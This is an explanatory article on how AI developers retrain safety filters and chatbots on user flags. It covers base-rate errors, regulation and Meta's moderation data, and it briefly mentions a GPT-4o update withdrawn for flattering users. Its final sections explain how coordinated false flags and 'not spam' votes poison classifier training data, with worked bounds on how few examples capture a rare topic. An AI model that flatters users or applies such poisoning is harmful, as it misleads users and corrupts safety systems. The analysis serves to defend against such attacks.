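# Retraining AI safety systems on user flags: what goes wrong and how to test for it

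## How user flags become training data

Many chatbots and image generators have a button, often a thumbs-down, that lets users report an output as harmful. Such a report is called a flag. (Social platforms, which have collected flags for much longer, also call them reports or notices.) Developers read flags to find out what is going wrong with a product. Some also retrain the AI system on the flagged outputs, so that it produces fewer like them or stops them before anyone sees them. Email providers have long done the same with spam filters, training them on messages that users mark as junk.

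A deployed AI service usually has two parts that flags can change, a generator and a filter. The generator is the model that produces the outputs users see. The filter is a separate classifier that scores each input or output for harm and blocks anything above a threshold set by the developer. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies with the most advanced models, lists filtering as a separate safety measure from training a model to refuse. Different companies often control the generator and the filter. A small company that builds an app on a rented generator may be unable to retrain it. Aquino (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, writing for Google's app store, advises such developers to add their own input and output controls rather than rely only on the filters that came with the model.

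### One flagged answer, step by step

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how many paracetamol tablets are safe in a day, and the chatbot gives a number well over the limit. The filter scores the answer at 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The threshold for blocking is 0.8, so the user sees the answer. This is a false negative, a harmful output that the filter treats as harmless. A false positive is a harmless output that the filter blocks, such as a correct answer about the same tablets. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would block the dangerous answer, but also every harmless answer scoring between 0.3 and 0.8.

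Because harmful outputs are rare, a filter that wrongly blocks even a small share of harmless answers can block more harmless answers than harmful ones. In an invented example, a service produces a million answers a day, 1,000 of them harmful. Its filter misses 10% of the harmful answers and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 900 harmful answers and 9,990 harmless ones, so about eleven in every twelve blocked answers are harmless. Of the harmful answers, users can flag only the 100 that the filter misses.

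The user in the example, a nurse, presses thumbs-down and picks "harmful" from a short menu of reasons. The company stores the conversation, normally in full, because whoever judges the answer later will need to know the question.

The next step is triage, deciding which flags get attention and how much. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes this step in detail for an older system, BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. The paper covers about fifteen weeks of use and some 227,000 conversations. Users flagged roughly one bot message in a thousand as inappropriate, while "off topic" and "nonsensical" flags were each eight to ten times as common. Xu and colleagues sent all 2,272 "inappropriate" messages to paid crowdworkers for checking, but only 1,495 of the 21,584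 "off topic" ones.

The check produces a label, the verdict attached to an example when engineers train on it. For BlenderBot, three crowdworkers judged each message, and the majority decided its label. Of the messages users had flagged as inappropriate, the crowdworkers rated 46% as good. A company that skipped this step and labeled every flagged message "harmful" would have taught its system to avoid those good messages too.

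A reviewer has now labelled the paracetamol answer harmful. Engineers add it to the filter's training set and train the classifier again, adjusting its internal numbers until its scores fit the labels as closely as possible. The new filter should score that answer above the threshold. It will also give higher scores to similar answers, which may share the dangerous advice or merely the combination of tablets and numbers. A wrong label therefore affects the scores of many other answers too.

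Engineers can also use the same flag to train the generator. Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on prompts paired with good answers, which makes such answers more probable. The flag supplies only a bad answer, so someone has to write a good one. In preference training, people, or a model standing in for them, mark which of two answers to a prompt is better, and training shifts the generator towards the preferred kind. Often a second model, called a reward model, is trained to predict these judgments and scores the generator's answers. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can also contribute to the score, as they did in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users.

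For BlenderBot, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the crowdworkers' verdicts and users' ratings, then used it to grade messages. They then applied Cringe Loss, which makes well-graded responses more likely and badly graded ones less likely, so nobody had to write corrections.

Finally, the company deploys the new filter and generator. Users then see different outputs, and the next batch of flags is about those outputs.

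### Rules and terms of service

Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy for its Play store requires Android apps that generate content with AI to let users flag offensive outputs without leaving the app. Developers "should" then use the reports to inform filtering and moderation, but this wording doesn't require them to retrain a model, and a developer could plausibly comply by adding a phrase to a blocklist. The rule dates from October 2023 and was the store's first separate policy on generative AI, according to 9to5Google's *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report offensive* (2023). Google modelled it on the reporting system it already required for content that users post. The rule covers chatbots, image generators and apps that fake the voice or video of real people. It exempts apps that only summarise documents, and productivity apps that add AI to an existing feature,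 such as drafting in an email program.

In later guidance, Google comes closer to asking developers to train on user feedback. Sharma (2024), in *Enabling safe AI experiences on Google Play*, explained that Google singled out generative apps because users' interactions directly shape the apps' output. By August 2026, Aquino was telling developers to use user feedback and failed prompts to fine-tune their guardrails.

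The companies that build the large generators give themselves broad permission to train on user conversations. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allows the company to train on a user's conversations unless the user opts out, and opting out does not cover conversations the user has rated or conversations flagged for safety review. Safety flags need not come from users. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* said that the company's own systems flagged suspected violations, and that the company trained both its safety classifiers and its internal generative models on the flagged material. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lists a detection system less likely to flag harmless conversations as one aim of that year's changes, so the company wants the data to reduce false positives as well as misses.

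Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when a consumer gives a thumbs rating, the company keeps the entire conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's ID before using it, and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy, but it would also seem to remove the history an engineer would need to tell careful flaggers from careless ones, unless the company works that out before removing the link. A separate page with the same title covers business customers. Anthropic does not train on their conversations by default, but it may train on those that users rate. The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can turn off the rating button.

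OpenAI has a similar arrangement. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, it reserves the right to train on the whole conversation after a thumbs up or down, even if the user has opted out of training. These documents cover what the companies may do with a rating, but not how many ratings become labels or who checks them beforehand.

China regulates more of the chain from complaint to retraining. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023, require providers to set up easy complaint portals, publish their complaint procedures and response times, and tell complainants the outcome (Article 15). When a provider discovers illegal content, it must stop generating it, correct the problem through measures such as further training the model, and report to the authorities (Article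 14). No article requires providers to train on complaints as such, but a complaint is an obvious way for a provider to discover illegal content, which triggers the duty to correct it. Illegal content also includes more than most users elsewhere would call harmful. For example, Article 4 prohibits content that damages the nation's image.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, requires providers to have staff who collect and analyse complaints. Providers must also fix safety problems found in service through targeted fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other methods. A second person must approve every safety label, and the standard calls for a new safety assessment when a model has an important update. The standard's American translators question how enforceable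 its stricter parts are, given how fast Chinese companies release models.

The 2023 measures still apply, and rules for AI companions that took effect on 15 July 2026 add their own complaint duty, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains. The new rules also forbid providers to train on sensitive personal information from users' conversations without separate consent, unless another law allows it. This matters for flags because the conversations people flag on a companion app are likely to contain a lot of such information.

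### Why developers want flags

Flags cost the developer very little. BlenderBot's users supplied more than 155,000 ratings, good and bad, without pay. Even if a company checks every flag, reviewers can use the flags to decide where to look. Xu and colleagues found that crowdworkers judged 54% of the bot messages flagged as inappropriate to be bad in some way, compared with 17.5% of the messages that received no user feedback. For the same effort, a reviewer therefore finds about three times as many bad messages by checking those flagged as inappropriate as by checking those without feedback.

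Flags are also current. A test written in March will not cover a drug scare in June or a trick for evading the filter that spreads in July, but users meet both as soon as they appear. Users also ask things that testers do not think of. The Chinese standard requires a provider's bank of test questions to have at least 2,000 entries and be updated every month, which is a lot of work but still yields very few questions compared with a few weeks of public use. Xu and colleagues argue more generally that data from hired annotators may not match what real users talk about, and that safety training built on it may fail when real users arrive, so there is no full substitute for deploying the system and learning from what happens. In their own trial, evaluators rated 94.4% of the retrained bot's responses as good, up from 85.3% for its predecessor. However, the retraining combined users' ratings with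 thousands of crowdworker judgements, so the result does not show what users' ratings would have achieved alone.

### Why a flag is not an independent measurement

Flags are hard to interpret once they feed into training, because the people who file them want to do more than report what they saw, and the system under test influences what they see.

The nurse flags a dangerous answer because she wants it removed, and her flag is also an accurate label. Someone else may flag an accurate answer about a politician, a religion or a company for the same reason, and training on flags gives them a way to remove it. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, studied the clearest case, in which users deliberately give a chatbot's developers wrong labels. An earlier defence trained a model on other people's labels and discarded examples from users whose labels it could not predict. Ilagan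 points out that a large group of trolls can defeat this defence by coordinating their labels, because the model then learns to predict those labels. The BlenderBot data give only mild cause for concern. Crowdworkers overruled 50% of "inappropriate" flags from conversations with many toxic or hostile messages, and 44% of those from ordinary conversations. But BlenderBot's users had little to gain by flagging a research demo, and there is no known organised campaign against it.

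The deployed system also determines what users can flag. They cannot flag an answer that the filter blocked, so the 9,990 harmless answers blocked in the invented example never appear in the flags. Conversations that a company's own detectors select for safety review are similarly biased toward what the detectors already notice. Changing the generator also changes the flags. In early public use of two versions of Meta's bot, users flagged 0.16% of the larger model's turns as rude or inappropriate and 0.04% of the smaller one's, according to *BlenderBot 3* (2022). The rates alone do not show whether the larger model was ruder or drew different users.

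Retraining turns this into a loop in which deploying a model changes the data it will later learn from. Mathematicians study this as performative prediction. Suppose the company retrains and releases the system after the nurse's flag, and complaints about paracetamol stop. The generator may now give the right dose, or the filter may now block every answer that mentions a dose, including the correct ones. The flags would look the same in both cases.

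## Working out what a flag is evidence of

Like a medical test, user flagging can go wrong in two ways. Some harmful outputs get no flag, and people flag some harmless ones, for many different reasons. To know how far to trust a flag, a developer needs to know how often each error happens and how common harmful outputs are, but companies publish little about these figures.

### What people mean when they flag

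Suppose the chatbot now gives the correct daily limit for paracetamol, and five users flag the answer as harmful. One is thinking of a different drug and believes the limit is too high. One thinks chatbots should never discuss doses. One finds the answer rude, and another is annoyed that the chatbot refused his previous request. The fifth is a father reading his daughter's conversation, who sees that she had just written about wanting to hurt herself. The developer receives five identical flags, though only the father's is about a real danger. Even his flag applies only to the answer in that conversation, so if engineers trained the filter on it without the earlier messages, the filter might block a correct answer for everyone.

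*What is a flag for?* (Crawford and Gillespie, 2014) traced this ambiguity to how social platforms design their flags. On Vine, a video app that has since closed, flagging took one click, and users could neither give a reason nor withdraw the flag. Other platforms offered menus, but each menu reflected how the company preferred to sort complaints. Flickr's users could report that a photo had the wrong rating but could not ask for its removal. Nor could users mark something as disturbing but worth keeping. YouTube had to make that judgement itself in 2009, when users heavily flagged a video of Neda, an Iranian woman whom military police had shot during street protests. YouTube decided that the video broke its rules on violence but kept it up as news. The flags were accurate about the violence, but a filter trained on them would have learned to block the video.

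A menu can also make disapproval look like a factual claim. Several Facebook users flagged a still from the British soap opera *EastEnders*, showing two men kissing, as graphic sexual content. Facebook removed it, then put it back and apologised after critics pointed out that kisses between men and women drew no such response. Other flags have little to do with the content. Crawford and Gillespie mention people who flag a competitor's posts, or who flag someone in revenge for an offence elsewhere.

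Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023), in *Cleaning Up the Streets*, interviewed 25 people who had each flagged a social media post within the past month. The interviewees went by their own sense of right and wrong rather than the platform's rules, which few had read. They decided to flag first and then picked the category that fitted best, so a reviewer cannot assume that someone who chose "harassment" had the platform's definition in mind. Several had flagged posts because friends asked them to. Most looked at the post before agreeing, but one man said he might not. He also "liked" offensive posts because he expected this to help them spread and attract more flags, so positive feedback can be as misleading as negative feedback.

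No interviewee admitted to misusing flags, although Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which gamers flagged teammates they blamed for losing. The researchers prioritised people from marginalised groups and spoke only to people who flag, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of motives than of how common each one is.

### How often reviewers uphold flags

One way to estimate how many flags are about real harm is to count the flags that reviewers uphold, meaning that they agree with the flag and act on it. Published figures vary widely, partly because companies count different things.

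Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) records 22,125,467 flags from users of its messaging app, Snapchat, in the second half of 2025, and 6,858,386 enforcement actions in response, or 31 for every 100 flags. The ratio varied widely with the reason for the flag, from 51 per 100 for sexual content to 14 for harassment and bullying and 0.7 for false information. (The 61.8% listed for sexual content in one column is the category's share of all enforcement actions, not a rate per flag.) Sexual content is fairly easy to recognise, but the flagger and the poster often disagree about whether a claim is false, and many false claims break no rule. Reviewers may also file a case under a different reason from the one the user chose, which would distort the ratios for single categories.

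Discord's *Transparency Report* (2026), for March 2025 to March 2026, shows an even wider gap. The chat service received 477,909 flags for misinformation and took action on six accounts. It does not publish the share of its 34,304,587 non-spam flags that it upheld. Dividing account actions by flags would not give that share, because Discord's own detection systems prompted some of the actions. Discord also warns that a single incident can generate many flags.

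Jodel, an app for anonymous local posts, is at the other extreme. Its figures for Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2025 add up to 7,061,729 flagged items and 4,941,831 enforcements, a rate of 70% (Jodel, 2026). These figures count pieces of content and exclude actions by Jodel's automated systems. Jodel made these decisions through what it calls its user moderation system. If the moderators are users, the high rate may show only that Jodel's users tend to agree with one another.

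Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues (2015), in *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering*, studied 10 million flags from Yahoo Answers, where human inspectors checked flagged posts before deleting them. The number of flags each user filed correlated with the number inspectors upheld, at 0.80 for questions and 0.92 for answers. These correlations do not establish the paper's conclusion that a flag was very likely to be valid, because the correlation would have been 1 even if inspectors had rejected exactly nine in ten of every user's flags. They do suggest that the heaviest flaggers were not much less accurate than everyone else.

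The rate can vary widely depending on what is counted. Suppose that 50 people flag one harmful post, and 50 others each flag a different harmless post. Half of the 100 flags are correct, but only one of the 51 flagged posts is harmful (about 2%), and the platform takes only one enforcement action for the 100 flags (1%). Snap's ratio is calculated like the 1% and Jodel's apparently like the 2%. Neither is comparable with the 54% of "inappropriate" flags that crowdworkers upheld for BlenderBot, because each of those flags concerned a message in the user's own conversation.

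An upheld rate also depends on who or what reviews the flags. Snap's median time from flag to enforcement was about one minute, which Snap credits partly to automated technology, so software probably made many of the decisions. When a classifier decides which flags are right, the rate partly measures how often users agree with the classifier. Retraining that classifier on the flags it upheld would mostly train it on its own decisions.

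### Why most flags can be wrong when harm is rare

When harmful outputs are rare, even careful users will file mostly false flags, and the same problem affects a filter's blocks. Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. Users flag 5% of the harmful outputs and 0.05% of the harmless ones, so a harmful output is 100 times as likely to be flagged. They file 50 correct flags and about 500 false ones, so only about 9% of the flags are correct. The other 950 harmful outputs (95%) get no flag.

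In general, let *h* be the share of outputs that are harmful, *t* the share of harmful outputs that users flag, and *f* the share of harmless outputs that they flag. Then:

share of flags that are correct = *th* / (*th* + *f*(1 − *h*))

Once false flags greatly outnumber correct ones, this is close to *h* multiplied by *t*/*f*. So when harm becomes ten times rarer, a flag becomes about ten times less likely to be correct, even if users behave as before. The table shows what happens as the generator improves.

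| Harmful share of outputs | Harmful outputs per million | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 500 | 495 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 | 500 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 5 | 500 | 1% |

Between the last two rows, harm falls by 90% but the number of flags falls by only 8%, from about 550 to 505. A manager who watched the flag count would conclude that the retraining had barely worked. A company runs a worse risk if it checks its flags when harm is at 1%, finds half of them correct, and then uses later flags as labels without review. Once harm has fallen to 0.01%, 99% of the new labels will be wrong.

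The false-flag rate in this example is close to BlenderBot's, where users wrongly flagged between 0.05% and 0.06% of good messages as inappropriate. More than half of all the "inappropriate" flags were still correct, because bad messages were common. If only 0.1% of messages had been bad, and users had flagged good and bad messages at the same rates, about one flag in 180 would have been correct. That comparison is rough, since the crowdworkers counted messages as bad for reasons other than harm.

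On Snapchat, false flags seem to be much rarer. Snap estimates that only about 0.01% of views contain content that breaks its rules, yet Snap takes 31 enforcement actions for every 100 flags. If users flagged 5% of the violating views, that ratio would mean they wrongly flagged only about one acceptable view in 90,000, compared with one in 2,000 in the example. This calculation is also crude, because Snap counts actions rather than correct flags. A chatbot company would need to measure its own false-flag rate, because using another company's could make its estimate wrong by a factor of 40 or more.

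Even when only 9% of flags are correct, a reviewer finds one harmful output in every eleven flags, compared with one in every 1,000 outputs picked at random.

### Harm that users do not flag

The 50 correct flags in the example are unlikely to be a fair sample of the 1,000 harmful outputs. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, Levy and Robinson (2022), who held senior technical posts at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the intelligence agency GCHQ, explained why some serious harms produce few flags. Children whom an adult is grooming online may not realise that they are being abused until serious harm has happened. Those who do realise may be ashamed, or afraid of the abuser, of the police or of their families finding out. When offenders share images with each other, nobody in the exchange wants to report it. Levy and Robinson call it ridiculous for a service not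 to offer reporting, but they object to relying on it alone.

Flags on chatbot answers have similar gaps. The nurse flagged the dangerous paracetamol answer because she knew the right dose, but most people who ask that question do not. Someone who asks for a convincing scam email and gets one has no reason to flag it, and may well press thumbs-up. The people the email deceives can't flag it because they never see the conversation.

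These gaps can make a retrained system look much safer than it is. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 harmful outputs are insults, and users flag 12% of them. Another 300 are plausible medical errors, which receive two flags in total. The remaining 300 are harmful answers that the users wanted, and nobody flags them. The total is still 50 correct flags, and 48 of them are for insults. If retraining removed every insult and changed nothing else, correct flags would fall by 96%, but harmful outputs would fall by only 40%.

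People also stay silent about harm they notice. Crawford and Gillespie point out that someone who does not flag a video may approve of it, may be offended but think it should stay up, or may doubt that flagging would make any difference. Zhang and colleagues interviewed someone who had seen a post accusing a sexual assault victim of lying. She thought it should come down, but did not flag it because she expected Twitter to treat it as an opinion. Other interviewees said they had become less likely to flag after platforms ignored their flags. How a company handles flags therefore affects how many it receives later. If users in the example lost faith and flagged 2.5% of harmful outputs instead of 5%, the number of correct flags would halve with no change in harm.

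The ease of reporting can also affect how many flags a platform receives. REPHRAIN, a British research centre on online harms, cites a nationally representative survey in which 69% of people thought platforms should make it easier to report harmful content. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* that Meta will let Facebook and Instagram users in the EU report illegal content in two clicks, as part of a settlement under the EU's Digital Services Act. If flags increase afterwards, the easier procedure could be one reason.

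Under-reporting is probably worse for chatbots than for social platforms, because usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer. If each viewer of a harmful post had an independent 5% chance of flagging it, a post with 100 viewers would get at least one flag 99% of the time. Even on a public site, though, users miss a lot. Kayes and colleagues found that about 40% of the users whom Yahoo Answers suspended had never received a flag. These users had fewer followers and posted less than users in good standing, so fewer people probably saw their posts.

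### Meta's decision to wait for flags

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began to rely much more on flags. Its filters had scanned for every kind of violation, but Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that they would now focus on illegal and severe ones and that Meta would wait for someone to report the rest. Meta would also raise the confidence level its filters had to reach before removing anything. Zuckerberg wanted fewer wrongful removals, and acknowledged that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" as a result. Fortune (2025) reported that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, was more worried by the changes to harmful-content policies than by the end of fact-checking, which got most of the attention. Meta would now wait for users to report self-harm, bullying and harassment.

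Meta can check the results without relying on flags by estimating prevalence, the share of views that contain violating content, from labelled samples of content. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation after the change, while wrongful removals in the United States fell by half. But bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the increase in bullying to a spike in March, and the increase in violent content partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes.

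Meta also acted on less content in that quarter and found a smaller share of it before users reported it. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* calls this share the proactive rate. The rate covers only content that Meta acted on, so it excludes violations that neither the filters nor users caught.

By the second quarter, US mistakes had fallen by more than 75%. However, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed a further rise in violent content on Facebook to the changes made to reduce mistakes. By the third quarter, that content made up 0.19–0.20% of views. It fell to 0.15–0.16% in the fourth, still more than double the level of late 2024, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The size of the increase is uncertain because a change in reviewers' training during the third quarter affected how they labelled the samples. Still, Meta said adjustments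 to its automated detection caused the later fall. For violent content, users' flags do not seem to have made up for what the filters stopped catching.

The improvement in accuracy may also be smaller than it looks. In December 2024 Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the share of correct removals above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, only a modest improvement on the earlier estimate. The number of US mistakes fell much more, which would make sense if Meta was simply removing less, although the later accuracy figures are global and so not directly comparable.

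Outside groups are less reassured about the effects on users. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, argued that the January changes also affected how Meta assesses violations such as hate speech, so stable figures may not reflect what is happening on its platforms. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (eNCA, 2026) probably covers the same research, including a sharp rise in violent threats against members of Congress. These findings and Meta's figures could both be right, because prevalence is an average over everything people view on the platform. Abuse of a few hundred politicians could increase several times over and barely change that average.

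Meta's quarterly summaries omit how many flags it received and what share it upheld, so outsiders cannot tell how well users did the job the filters used to do. Meta plans to use AI tools to help measure prevalence in its next reports, which will make comparisons with 2024 even harder.

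## Coordinated false flags and how many it takes

In coordinated false flagging, people organise to flag content they know is acceptable, or don't care whether it is, to get it suppressed. People who flag acceptable content by mistake or out of dislike mostly act separately, so their errors scatter across many topics, while an organised group can aim all its flags at one. Other groups use feedback to get harmful content past a filter. Either way, a small group can have a large effect if few other people have labelled content on the same subject.

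### Two aims

Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, described both aims, drawing on Google's experience of fighting abuse. In "feedback weaponization", people misuse a feedback system to get good content classed as abusive. In "model skewing", attackers pollute the training data to shift the filter's boundary between good and bad in their favour. In all his examples of skewing, attackers pass off something harmful, such as spam or malware, as acceptable.

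Suppose a chatbot correctly warns that a herbal painkiller can damage the liver. The manufacturer's staff might flag the warning as harmful, which requires only a flag button. A spammer advertising the same pills would mark his own emails as "not spam" to get them through, which requires a way to vouch for content. He has an advantage over the staff because he writes the emails and can choose their wording.

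False flags can do harm without retraining if a platform removes content as soon as enough people flag it. Retraining takes longer, but can extend the damage to content that nobody flagged. Attackers can also use praise to cause harm. Bursztein described cases in which they artificially boosted innocent people's content, sometimes in the hope that Google would penalise the owners.

### Known campaigns

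The best evidence that people attack training data through feedback comes from email. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, analysed four months of votes from a large web mail provider whose users helped identify spam. Spammers used bots to control large numbers of hijacked accounts. The bots sent spam and also voted "not spam" on incoming spam. These votes got the messages labelled as legitimate, so the spammers could keep sending from the same internet addresses for longer.

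Existing detection methods missed this voting. The researchers developed a new one based on clustering, which groups accounts that behave alike and so can find accounts that look ordinary individually. It found 1.1 million potentially hijacked accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. If that rate is the share of honest accounts wrongly caught, the method would still misidentify 1,700 of every million honest users. The researchers rated it nearly ten times as effective as the clustering methods then used to find hijacked accounts that send spam. A simpler rule, such as ignoring votes from new accounts, would probably have failed, because the hijacked accounts belonged to real people.

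Spammers later used the same tactic against Gmail. Bursztein wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to throw off the filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein did not report how many accounts took part or whether any attempt changed what the filter blocked, so we can infer that spammers thought the tactic worth repeating, but not whether it worked on Gmail.

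In the clearest documented case of false flagging to silence people, Meta removed a network in Vietnam in late 2021 that had falsely flagged activists and other public critics of the Vietnamese government to try to get them thrown off Facebook. Gleicher reports in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* that the network filed hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against its targets. It relied mainly on authentic accounts and duplicates, so a search for fake accounts alone would have missed much of it. Meta's announcement did not give the number of activists who lost their accounts. It also did not mention retraining, so the case is evidence of motive and scale but not of damage to a filter.

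Other campaigns relied on volunteers. Bursztein described a group from the message board 4chan that left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017 to lower its ranking in Google's and Apple's stores. In *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*, Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024) cite earlier reports of activists using flags to close porn performers' Instagram accounts, and of political groups using them against rivals on Facebook. They also held design workshops with 18 people, including five moderators of large online communities. One moderator wanted communities to be able to correct a hate-speech model when it wrongly labeled their posts hateful. She also expected some communities to abuse this by marking hateful posts as "not hateful", a trick spammers also use on email filters.

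Meta's most recent threat report, *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), has no section on false flagging. It was published in August, is mostly about the first half of the year, and covers scams, influence operations, misuse of AI, terrorist organisations and commercial spyware. But Meta's *Security* page still lists "mass reporting", the company's term for coordinated false flagging, as a current threat. The page's total of more than 200 takedowns since 2017 also includes covert influence operations, espionage and organised harassment. It is therefore hard to tell whether false-flagging campaigns have become rarer or Meta publishes less about them.

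The August report describes how Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan. Meta believes the makers were probably storing them until they were old enough to look established. It treated them as a fraud problem and did not link them to flagging, but accounts like these could help a false-flag campaign get past a rule that ignores flags from new users.

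### How large a group must be

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) calculates how much of the training data a group must control to teach a classifier an association of its choice. The motivating example was gig workers trying to influence the platforms they work for, but the mathematics also applies to false flags.

In their model, each person contributes one training example, made up of some content *x* and a label *y*. The group adds a chosen pattern to its members' content and gives all of it the same target label. The company then trains a classifier on everyone's examples together. The result uses these quantities:

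- *P*₀ is the distribution of examples before the group changes anything.
- α is the group's share of the people, and therefore of the examples.
- *g*(*x*) is the content *x* with the pattern added.
- *y*\* is the target label.
- ξ is the share of ordinary content, drawn from *P*₀, that already has the pattern. The smaller ξ is, the rarer the pattern.
- *f* is the trained classifier.
- *S*(α) is the group's success rate, the probability that *f* gives *g*(*x*) the label *y*\* when *x* is a random piece of ordinary content.

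*Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of research on models that change the data they predict, gives the result in its simplest form. If the company trains the best possible classifier on the combined data, then:

*S*(α) ≥ 1 − ξ(1 − α)/α

For any particular piece of content, the best classifier assigns whichever label is most common in the data. The group can therefore lose only on content for which other people have supplied at least as many examples as it has. Other people's examples with the pattern make up a share ξ(1 − α) of all the data, so the group can lose on at most that amount of its own data, which is a fraction ξ(1 − α)/α of its total.

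The bound is easier to use with counts. If the group supplies *C* examples with its chosen pattern and everyone else supplies *H*, the group's success rate is at least 1 − *H*/*C*. A group that supplies five times as many of these examples as everyone else combined has a success rate of at least 80%, whether the dataset has ten thousand examples or ten million.

This is why rare topics take the fewest examples to capture. The table shows how many examples a group needs to be sure of 80% success in a dataset of one million.

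| Share of ordinary content with the pattern (ξ) | Examples the group needs | Group's share of the data (α) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47,619 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 4,975 | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 500 | 0.05% |

A campaign against all answers about football would need a huge number of flags, while one against answers about a small religion or a local politician might need only a few hundred.

A group also needs fewer examples when the topic divides honest users. The full bound multiplies ξ by Δ, the largest margin by which the ordinary data favour another label over the group's target on any piece of content. If honest users label every answer on a topic harmless 60% of the time and harmful 40% of the time, Δ is 0.2. A group that wants the answers labelled harmful then needs about a fifth as many examples as it would if everyone agreed they were harmless.

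A less accurate classifier raises the number again. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, replace Δ with (Δ + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε), where ε limits how far the classifier's estimated label probabilities may stray from the proportions in the data. When Δ is 1 and ε is 0.1, the group needs roughly 50% more examples. (The treatment of ε in the original 2023 paper contained an error, which Hardt and colleagues corrected in 2024.)

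The formula gives a minimum for the group's success. A developer can treat a positive result as a warning, but the group may still succeed when the result is zero or below.

### Forty accounts against one topic

Suppose a chatbot often answers questions about a small religious community, and each month 200 people correctly flag one insulting answer each. Then 40 accounts start flagging accurate answers about the community's beliefs, each flagging 25 a month. The topic now draws 1,200 flags a month, 1,000 of them from the campaign. If the company uses flags as labels without checking them, five out of six of its new "harmful" labels on this topic will be wrong. If the service receives 100,000 flags a month in total, the campaign adds only 1%, so someone watching the total would probably not notice.

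If the company counts only one flag per account on each topic, the campaign's contribution falls to 40 flags out of 240, or 17%, the same as the 40 accounts' share of the flaggers. A flag button normally lets one person supply many examples, and the limit brings flagging closer to Hardt and colleagues' model, in which each person supplies one.

The organisers would need 1,000 accounts to get back to 83%. That would be hard for 40 angry people, but not for spammers with a million hijacked accounts. Bursztein recommended limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving a user's later reports less weight. But he also warned that widespread rate limits are a major reason criminals trade in accounts and internet addresses.

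Cutting the campaign's share to 17% may not protect the topic. In training, accurate answers about the community that are labelled "harmless" counteract the false flags. Honest flags don't, because they also label answers "harmful". If the training set has 200 accurate answers labelled harmless, the bound gives the unlimited campaign a success rate of at least 1 − 200/1,000, or 80%. With the limit, there are only 40 false flags against those 200 labels, and the bound guarantees the campaign no success. But if nobody has labelled any accurate answers harmless, even 40 false flags could train the filter to block them.

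A company can also protect a topic by collecting more harmless examples. If reviewers added 4,800 accurate answers, the new total of 5,000 would outnumber even the unlimited campaign by five to one. This is much easier for one known target than for every rare topic someone might attack.

### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested their theory on 29,783 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained a small language model on 25,000 of them to predict which of ten IT skills each person had, and kept the rest for testing. A simulated group inserted an unusual dash throughout its members' résumés and changed their labels to a target skill. The researchers then put the same dash into every test résumé and counted how often the model ranked the target skill first.

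The group succeeded consistently with well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. Groups that could change only the text of their résumés, and not the labels, had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, or between 1% and 5% of the dataset. Even then, the model included the target skill in its predictions but did not reliably rank it first. Control over labels greatly reduced the number of résumés needed, and users have that control when a company trains on their flags without checking them.

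Further runs, from a total of more than 2,000, fitted the theory. Training the model for longer made it easier to manipulate, because it learned the group's pattern more thoroughly. Randomising some of the other labels also helped the text-only groups, because it weakened the evidence against them. The frequency of the dash hardly mattered, because almost nobody outside the group used it.

The 0.5% figure is much more relevant to spammers than to people flagging someone else's content. A spammer can put something unusual in his own emails, as the group did with its résumés. The people who flagged Vietnamese activists could not add a secret mark to the activists' posts, so they had to target something already there, such as a name or a cause. Other users may have supplied honest examples containing it.

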